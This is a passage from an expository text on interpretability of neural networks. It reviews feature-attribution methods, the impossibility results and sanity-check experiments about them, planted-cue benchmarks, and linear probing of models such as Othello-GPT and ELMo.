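Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM fall outside the argument because they use hidden activations. Sundararajan and colleagues show this for LRP and DeepLIFT with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The networks f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) compute the same function, because both output 0 when x₁ is below 1 and their formulas coincide otherwise. At the input (3, 1) with an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g, so its attributions can depend on how a network implements a function.

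A method whose output can depend on a network's internals won't necessarily detect the difference that matters. Networks A and B contain no constant terms, so the basic LRP rule reduces to gradient times input and gives (0, 0.8, 0) for both. DeepLIFT with an all-zero baseline gives the same result.

Deep SHAP, a faster relative of SHAP, does separate the two networks. It computes Shapley values one layer at a time and passes them back, so it lacks SHAP's invariance. Under its layer rule as Deng and colleagues state it, the scores are (0.40, 0.35, 0.05) for Network A and (0.64, 0.20, −0.04) for Network B. Someone would need both networks to make this comparison, and could then tell that they differ inside, but not that one of them computes "glass".

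Deng and colleagues show that Grad-CAM, before its final ReLU, amounts to a form of gradient times input that treats the hidden neurons of one layer as the inputs. Its map can therefore differ between networks that compute the same function. However, the map adds the channels together, so it still doesn't show what the layer responded to.

### Trained networks are not arbitrary

Unlike real networks, Networks A and B weren't produced by training. If training on car pictures nearly always produced networks like A, a network's behaviour would be good evidence of how it works inside. The proof doesn't rule this out. It shows that the scores can't determine which concepts a network uses, but they could still be evidence that some answers are more likely than others.

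Bayes' rule shows where such evidence would have to come from. The odds of A against B, after seeing the scores, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(scores | A) / P(scores | B)

Both networks are certain to produce the same scores, so this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose researchers had looked inside 100 trained car networks with this behaviour and found "glass" in 90 of them. Odds of nine to one would then be reasonable for finding it in the next such network. Those odds would be based on the networks already examined, and the heatmap would only show that the new network behaves like them.

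Behaviour is better evidence that a network doesn't use a concept than that it does. If no change to the wheels in any picture altered the output, the network could not be using "wheel" to compute it, though it might still represent wheels. Real networks with different internals may also usually differ on some unusual inputs, so enough testing would tell them apart. How consistently training produces such differences is an empirical question, and answering it requires looking inside the networks. A more direct test for a single network is to alter its "glass" direction and see whether the output changes.

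### Scoring combinations of inputs

One score per input can't show that the wheel and the glass work only together. Interaction scores fill this gap by scoring sets of inputs. The basic quantity is the Harsanyi dividend from game theory. If v(T) is the output with only the parts in T present, the dividend of a set S is

H(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} · v(T)

The dividend of a set S is the output from S minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets. The dividends for the car follow from the eight masks used earlier.

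| Parts | Dividend |
|---|---|
| Any single part | 0 |
| Wheel and side window | 0.8 |
| Wheel and windscreen | 0.2 |
| Side window and windscreen | 0 |
| All three | −0.2 |

These values add up to the output of 0.8 and describe the function quite well. No part affects the output alone, the wheel affects it when combined with either kind of glass, and the −0.2 corrects for the fact that a second piece of glass adds nothing.

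Ordinary attribution scores distribute these dividends among the inputs. SHAP splits each dividend equally among its members, so the wheel gets 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.067 = 0.433. Occlusion gives every member the whole dividend, so the wheel gets 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, first described seven methods this way, and the later paper by Deng and colleagues extends the analysis to fourteen. They write the network as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the inputs, and prove that a set's dividend equals the sum of all terms that involve exactly its members. Integrated gradients splits each term in proportion to the powers. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, it gives two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂, while SHAP gives one half to each. Gradient times input omits the joint terms. For x₁x₂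 at (1, 1), it gives 1 to each input, a total of 2, although the output rises by only 1.

Deng and colleagues also propose three principles for judging such a division. A method should leave little of the series unexplained, assign joint effects only to the inputs involved, and distribute each effect in full. The common version of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately violates the second principle because it assigns some joint effects to inputs that aren't involved in them. Integrated gradients, SHAP and one version of DeepLIFT satisfy all three, even though their scores can differ, so the principles give no basis for choosing among them.

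ReLU networks have corners and therefore no Taylor series, so Deng and colleagues substitute softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. They checked their formulas on a small network with smooth units, trained on handwritten digits. For the seven methods they tested, the predicted scores were within 3% of the actual ones. Their baseline was a noisy copy of the input. A baseline farther away, such as a black image, would be a harder test, because they kept only Taylor terms with up to two factors.

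A set of d inputs has 2ᵈ subsets, so nobody can compute every dividend for a long text. Integrated Hessians covers only pairs of inputs, by applying integrated gradients a second time to the scores from the first. SPEX, a recent method for language models, masks many combinations of words and searches for a few large interactions, on the assumption that most are close to zero.

Dividends use only outputs, so they are the same for Networks A and B. The formula breaks every function down into sets of inputs, so the table includes "wheel with side window" and "wheel with windscreen" for both networks. Network B does compute these pairs, but no unit or direction in Network A stands for either of them. Integrated Hessians is a partial exception. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so users of the method first replace ReLU with softplus, and the softplus versions of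 A and B no longer agree exactly. Any difference in their scores would come from the replacement and wouldn't identify "glass".

### Different behaviour, same scores

Many users don't need to know what happens inside a model. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both questions are about how the output changes near one input, so implementation invariance is not a problem. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular methods can fail at even these questions.

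The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the function's output minus its average output over the baseline, which may be a single point or a distribution. A method is linear if, whenever the function is a sum of functions of single inputs, f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), each input gets the score it would get from its own fⱼ alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

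Two invented loan models show the problem. Each gives an approval score that depends only on income t, the applicant has t = 1, and the baseline is t = 0:

f₀(t) = t

f₁(t) = min(1.5t, 2 − t)

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so any complete method gives income a score of 1 in both. A slightly higher income would raise the applicant's output under f₀ and lower it under f₁. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the input would raise the output.

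Bilodeau and colleagues frame the general case as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the scores and must decide between two hypotheses about the network, such as "the output rises with income near this applicant" and "it falls". Any decision rule is allowed, including a random one. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Each is measured on the network for which the rule does worst. A perfect rule scores 1 on both, but for every complete and linear method,

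specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof works like the loan example. If a function depends on only one input, completeness and linearity fix that input's score at f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. This formula doesn't include the slope near x, so one can choose any behaviour near x and then change the function farther away until the score takes any desired value. Two functions, one for each hypothesis, can therefore have identical scores. Any rule the user applies to the scores rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability τ for both functions. Specificity is then at most 1 − τ and sensitivity at most τ, which gives the inequality.

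The bending requires two assumptions. Part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, though a single training example there is enough. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that take a chosen form near x and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere and can be read from the scores.

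The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient can perfectly separate models that respond to an input from models that barely do, while complete and linear methods still can't beat guessing. In the car example, SHAP gives the wheel the highest score of the three, but the wheel's gradient is zero, which correctly indicates that slightly more or less wheel evidence would change nothing. For larger changes, the gradient fails because of saturation.

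### Do trained networks escape the theorem?

A worst case over all possible networks might have little to do with the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues address this first with a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1, then at x = 1 a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time. This condition isn't quite sufficient. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, the signs differ only about 2% of the time. The claim does hold if the baseline also averages zero.

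Their experiments are better evidence. They used five datasets of tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess, protein location and the age of abalone) and three of images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starts and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. To establish the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example, moved one input up or down by as much as 10% of its range, and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether the scores could predict two things:

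- whether raising an input increases the output more than lowering it does, as in the loan case
- whether the output is unusually sensitive to the input, as in the watermark case

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. For integrated gradients, a baseline with every input at its lowest value generally worked better than a baseline of zeros. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing, but in many cases they didn't. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for a local slope to be informative.

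The results for tabular data are a problem for anyone who uses SHAP to advise an applicant. The image results are harder to apply, because the experiments treated single pixels as the inputs and sampled ten of them at a time. Most people use a heatmap to look at regions, and a method could be useless for single pixels but still roughly right about a region such as a wheel.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead changing the input and rerunning the network. They give a formula for the number of runs needed when the output can't change faster than some known rate. Suppose that rate is at most 1, one input may vary by 5% of its range, and a user wants to detect any change in the output of more than 1%. Five random trials then find such a change with a probability of about 92%, and never report one that isn't there. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that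 vary together, and ten pixels need roughly 20,000.

### Correlated inputs and retraining

A loan model may have a choice between inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. A model that relies on the first and a model that relies on the second can make almost the same predictions on real applicants. They are different functions, so even an implementation-invariant method can score them differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what this does to rankings of inputs by importance. They consider scores for a model as a whole, such as the average size of an input's SHAP values, and want a ranking to be

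- faithful: it puts one input above another whenever the model's scores do
- stable: it stays the same when someone retrains the model
- complete: it decides every pair (this has nothing to do with scores adding up)

No ranking can have all three properties if the models have the Rashomon property, which means that for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. The proof is only four lines long, because a fixed ranking can't match two models that order the same two inputs differently.

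The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption. It is plausible when the inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference, because then either order is equally likely unless the scores tie exactly. Caraker and colleagues call their argument against exact ties informal. Correlation alone isn't enough, because if defaults depend on income and the debt ratio only tends to move with it, good models may all rank income first. For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues claim the result only where training makes one input in each group dominant.

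They report that retraining gradient-boosted models, which combine many small decision trees, changed SHAP's top-ranked input in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also verified the theorem with Lean, a proof-checking program, which confirms the deduction but not that real models satisfy the assumption. The title page, dated 22 May 2026, lists the three as independent researchers and names no journal or conference, so it is safest to treat the work as unreviewed. They also wrongly state that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP has both.

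Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values, which they say brings reversals below 1%. Interchangeable inputs are then roughly tied. The averaged ranking describes what such models tend to rely on, but it can be wrong about the specific model a bank uses.

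## Tests of input attribution where the right answer is known

Proofs can't show how often attribution scores mislead people in practice. To measure that, researchers need cases where they already know part of the right answer. They have created such cases by erasing what a network had learned, by planting a cue that the network has to use, and by inventing the whole setting. They also remove the highest-scoring parts of an input and check whether the output changes, but this test has to use the network's own response as the right answer.

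### Networks with random weights

If a heatmap reflects what a trained network has learned about recognising birds, the map should change when the network's weights are randomised. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took trained image classifiers, including Inception v3, and randomised the weights one layer at a time, from the output down to the input, until every layer was random. At each stage, they compared the map with the original.

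Maps from the plain gradient changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. Both kinds of map look much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues also count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but this depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's structural similarity (SSIM) scores were in the same high group as those of the two methods that failed.

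Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the maps were also similar when compared by absolute score. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods give black pixels a score of zero (for integrated gradients, when the baseline is black), so the shape of a handwritten digit on a black background is visible regardless of the weights.

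In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they fitted more than 95% of the shuffled examples. Such a network can only memorise its training examples and does no better than chance on new pictures. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again changed mainly in sign. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

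### Does failing the test condemn a method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures had biased the results. A standard picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a map that marks it may be accurate for both the trained network and the random one. The two maps can therefore be similar even if the method depends on the network.

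They therefore designed tasks where only part of the picture matters. In one task, each picture shows an object from one group of five classes beside an object from another group, for example an espresso beside a baboon, and only the first object determines the label. They fine-tuned a network on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both objects for a random network. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

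The evidence consists of example maps rather than measured similarities, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation can't respond to what a network has learned. The original problem remains, because on ordinary photographs, where most people use these maps, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for a trained network and a random one.

The result also depends on the network's architecture. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the test on three networks that draw boxes around objects. They judged by eye, on 15 pictures, how strongly the maps changed when all the weights were random. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN, while integrated gradients scored 7, 5 and 5. Guided backpropagation scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because it differs from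 the gradient only at ReLU units, and this detector has none, so the two methods are the same there. The sample is small and the scoring subjective, but these results are a good reason not to assume that a verdict on one architecture applies to another.

### Does passing it prove anything?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure noise gets an excellent result. SSIM contains the factor

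(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where A and B are corresponding patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero on average and the factor is close to zero, which the test counts as a large and desirable change. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good result to noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) points the same way. Every method there that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, and one suggested explanation was that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier.

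Binder and colleagues also argued that an accurate map should sometimes stay partly the same after randomization. If only the upper layers are randomized, the network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a stretch of plain lake surface, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so an accurate method must leave that stretch blank both before and after randomization.

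Regions that activate φ strongly also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for one neuron whose incoming weights are random with an average of zero. If one of two equally large groups of inputs to the neuron is at least ten times as active as the other, and its total contribution is positive, their result implies a chance of at most about 3% that the weaker group's contribution matches it. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, even the output can stay similar after a layer is randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of the image classifier ResNet-34, the scores for its 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores.

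They then ranked the methods by replacing the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches and measuring how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is roughly the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test. Several members of the group had helped to develop LRP, which does poorly on the randomisation test, so they had a stake in the result, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on their experiments. They advise treating the test as pass or fail and not ranking the methods that pass.

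Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. The first uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The second randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, without using a similarity score. This should stop pure noise from passing the test, because noise is as complex before randomization as after.

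Most of this work used convolutional networks. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches, and their attention blocks mix the patches, which makes it hard to say what each one contributed. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built a restricted version, the Hindered Transformer, in which attention can't mix the patches and the class score is a sum of their contributions. Its maps pass the randomisation test, because their correlation with the originals dropped below 0.5 once the final layer was randomised and stayed low. The restriction lowers ImageNet accuracy to 75.0%, against 83.6% for an ordinary transformer of the same depth. The result doesn't carry over to ordinary transformers, because the maps depend on the restriction.

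*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the random-network control beyond heatmaps to sparse autoencoders and other methods. A finding about a trained network should be clearly stronger than what the same analysis gives for a random one. The title refers to a brain-scan study in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead fish responding to photographs of people.

### Cues that the network must use

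Passing a randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. To test whether maps mark the right place, Zhou, Booth and colleagues made pictures in which only one region could help predict the label (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021). They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and replaced the species labels with coin flips. They then altered one region of every picture labelled positive by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding pixel noise or a watermark. Nothing else in the picture predicts the coin flip, so a network that scores well above 50% on new pictures must be using the altered region.

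The coin flips fix a weakness in earlier experiments. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues put dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and treated the background as the right answer for attribution. Zhou and colleagues found that a network could reach high accuracy on that dataset from the animal alone.

Of the 100 networks trained, 70% reached an accuracy above 95%. For those networks, almost all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region. None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to that. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in a region that covered 40% of the picture, where a random map would have put 40%.

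The methods often found a watermark when it was present but missed the place where it was absent, although its absence identified a negative picture. LIME, for example, can easily cover up a watermark but can't add one. As training went on and the networks relied more on the cue, the scores in the region mostly didn't rise, except for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP also worked better on more visible watermarks, but people need the most help with cues too faint to notice for themselves. The experimenters knew the outline of the region when they computed the 69%. Someone checking an ordinary network doesn't, and could easily overlook an area of the map that is only somewhat brighter than the rest.

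Coin flips are an extreme case, since in real data the genuine features usually help too. Zhou and colleagues therefore also kept each original label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. A model using only the genuine features can then reach an accuracy of at most r, while one using the cue can reach nearly 100%. If Shapley's rule divides the credit for accuracy between the two, the cue's share should be at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r is 0.8. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its scores for the other cues showed no such trend.

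The results for attention weights in text were worse. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network classified over 97% of new reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. In a variant where only the articles in the first half of a review matched the label, one trained network put nearly all its attention on those articles. Over 11 training runs, however, their average share was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. A single convincing attention map is therefore weak evidence, even when it is correct.

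Rationale models, which select some words and classify from those words alone, did much better. They found the articles almost perfectly in the simple task, but in the variant they often selected articles unrelated to the label.

### The same watermark, with and without information

A user who sees a watermark light up on a heatmap will probably conclude that the network has learned to rely on it. In a well-known case from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a classifier of horses and cars, and the map marked a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added the comparison that this case lacked. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions:

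- a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it was informative
- the same watermark on half of each, so that it was uninformative
- no watermark

The performance score is the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture above a random cat picture, where 0.5 is guessing. Networks from the first condition scored 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark no longer matched the class, so they had learned the shortcut. Networks from the second condition scored 0.89 on both.

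The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Whenever a test picture contained the watermark, its area received about twice the average importance, whichever condition the network came from. Clark and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in the watermark area's importance came from each factor:

| Method | Watermark present in the test picture | Watermark informative or uninformative in training |
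|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (a forerunner of guided backpropagation) | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based estimate of SHAP) | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, basic rule with a small constant | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, positive and negative contributions separate | 54% | 3% |
| Edge detector, no network | 39% | 0% |
| Brightness of the picture itself | 51% | 0% |

A further experiment suggests that much of the effect comes from how pictures are stored as numbers. Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that high values meant dark pixels, and trained new networks, which performed just as well. The watermark, which brightens its area, then received less importance under Gradient SHAP and the basic version of LRP, and in most cases under integrated gradients. If the baseline for integrated gradients stays at zero, reversing the encoding changes that baseline from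 black to white.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends mostly on how much something in the picture stands out. I hesitate to call every high score in their study a mistake.

A network trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures contained one, so the watermark did affect its output, and an attribution method is supposed to credit whatever does. Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which discard the sign, and the sign was the part of integrated gradients that responded to random weights in the test by Adebayo and colleagues. Neither point justifies the usual interpretation of such maps, because a bright watermark looks much the same whether or not the network has learned a shortcut.

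### Removing parts, and building everything from scratch

Most real pictures contain no planted cue, so researchers often test a map by removing the regions it scores highest. If the output falls quickly, they take the map to be accurate. This test can mislead when one part can substitute for another. Suppose the car picture has a side window and a windscreen that are equally clear, at 0.8 each. Removing either one leaves the output at 0.8, so a map that marks the side window appears wrong. Pictures with holes are also unlike the network's training pictures, and the holes themselves may change the output.

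Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), proposed by Hooker and colleagues, handles the holes left by deleted pixels by training new networks on pictures with the highest-scoring pixels removed. An attribution method passes if accuracy falls steeply. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports such a fall for two methods that learn which pixels to mask. Zhou and colleagues object that a new network can switch to a different cue. If the side window is gone, the network can learn to use the windscreen and be just as accurate, so a map that was right about the original network fails the test. ROAR measures whether the deleted pixels held information that nothing else in the picture supplies, not whether a particular network used them.

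Jeanneret and colleagues used removal without retraining on their transformer. They also used the reverse procedure, which starts with a blank picture and adds the highest-scoring regions first. The reverse procedure gives a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the predicted class becomes probable early. On ImageNet, the transformer's built-in maps scored 0.57, compared with 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for attention rollout on the same network.

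The benchmark *AttributionLab* (2023) is entirely synthetic, so the right answer doesn't have to be inferred from the network's response. Its settings are simpler than real datasets and networks, and are meant for checking a method before deployment.

Even complete knowledge of a network doesn't always determine what the scores should be, as the disagreement over the wheel in the car example showed. A synthetic benchmark can clearly show whether a method is right only where all reasonable definitions agree. For example, they agree that an input the function ignores should get no credit.

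### Where the cue is, and what it is

Suppose one network has learned that positive pictures are blurred in a certain region, and another that the same region has a shifted hue. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, the perfect map for both networks puts all the attribution inside that region, so a method could score perfectly without showing the user whether a network used blur or hue. Jeanneret and colleagues note the same limit for their transformer, whose maps show "where the decision was made, but not which features were used".

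One might try to avoid this problem by scoring properties instead of locations. Clark and colleagues did this with photographs of animals and vehicles. They described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation, and measured the share of importance assigned to lightness. In one training condition, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles, which made lightness informative about the class. In another, they darkened and lightened equal numbers of both, and in a third they left lightness unchanged.

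Networks from the first condition relied heavily on lightness, and their performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on pictures where lightness no longer matched the class. But four of the five attribution methods gave lightness a share of importance that rose and fell with the brightness of the test picture and barely differed between the training conditions. The exception, deconvolution, gave lightness a larger share in darkened and lightened pictures than in unaltered ones, but only for networks that had learned to rely on lightness.

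## Probing: what can be decoded from a layer

Researchers can test whether a network represents blur or hue, which a heatmap can't show, by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from a layer's activations. If a probe can separate blurred pictures from sharp ones using only the activations of layer 5, that layer contains information about blur.

### Training a linear probe

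For a concept such as "glass" in a car classifier, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect pictures and label each one 1 if it shows glass and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Run the trained network on every picture and record the activation vector h at one layer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
3. Set some of the pictures aside for testing.
4. On the rest, fit a logistic regression, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and p is the predicted probability of glass. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can.
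5. Measure the probe's accuracy on the pictures set aside.
6. Train a new probe at each layer and plot accuracy against depth.

The fitted weights w define a direction in the layer's activation space that may be the feature representing "glass". A linear probe can only compare a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, while a nonlinear probe has its own hidden layer and can compute more of the concept itself.

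Researchers usually interpret a rise in the curve as the point where the concept becomes available to the rest of the network. A layer can't contain more information about glass than the picture did, because the network computed the layer from the picture. But a simple classifier may be able to decode that information more easily from deeper layers.

### An Othello board inside a language model

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs caught in a line between two of the player's own. The network received only lists of moves, such as "A4", and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues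 also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

Nobody had shown the network a board, but which moves are legal depends on the state of the board. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of tiles wrong at every layer, while nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, so they concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

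Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" or empty, from the current player's point of view. They trained a linear probe for each layer and tested it on 1,000 new games. The table gives the percentage of tiles each kind of probe got right, from the first layer to the last.

| Layer | Black or white, linear probe | Black or white, nonlinear probe | Mine or yours, linear probe |
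|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, the linear probe gets about six of the 64 tiles wrong at the first layer, and about one tile in every four boards wrong at the seventh. Nanda and colleagues take this to mean that the network has largely worked out the board by the fourth layer. The linear probe's results for black and white were poor and flat across layers because the labels were wrong, even though the network did represent the board. A poor probe score therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

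An accuracy of 75% also has to be compared with a baseline. Nanda and colleagues report about 35% for a network with random weights, which is oddly low because always answering "empty" is right for about 53% of tiles. Li and colleagues got 71% to 73% from linear black/white probes on a random network, since even random weights preserve some information about which moves the players have made. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, the accuracy someone could reach by tracking where discs were placed and ignoring all flips. The linear black/white probe falls below this baseline. The linear mine/yours probe covers 92% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, which is much better evidence that the network tracks flips.

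### When the probe does the work

A linear probe can decode "glass" in the two car networks even where they have not computed it, because the probe can combine the two kinds of glass itself. Suppose the evidence for a side window (b) and a windscreen (c) can only be 0 or 1. Then b + c exceeds 0.5 exactly when there is glass, so a linear probe on the raw input decodes "glass" perfectly. A probe on the first layer of Network B, which never computes "glass", also succeeds on any picture with a clear wheel (a = 1). Two of that layer's units are then 1 − b and 1 − c, and their sum is below 1.5 exactly when there is glass.

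With text, a probe can also memorise words. A probe for "Texas" might learn from its training examples that "Dallas" goes with "Texas", whether or not the language model links the two. Testing the probe on Texan cities missing from its training data would expose this.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used the same tag everywhere the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

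| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task, but it learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, didn't help.

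Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Probes on an untrained version of the network reached 96.3%, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer is barely more useful than an untrained network. But selectivity was higher on the second layer than on the first (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut.

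*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike language because it always gives a word the same tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the subtraction with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe requires extra bits, so it gets less credit for the same accuracy.

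The control should measure how well a probe can do using its likely shortcut alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on two open language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict whether an activation vector from the model's written-out reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure. All 50 real probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

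### Removing what the probe found

A network may contain information that it never uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this by erasing what a probe had found and checking whether the network got worse at its own task. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their method trains a linear probe and then removes its direction from every activation vector:

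h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

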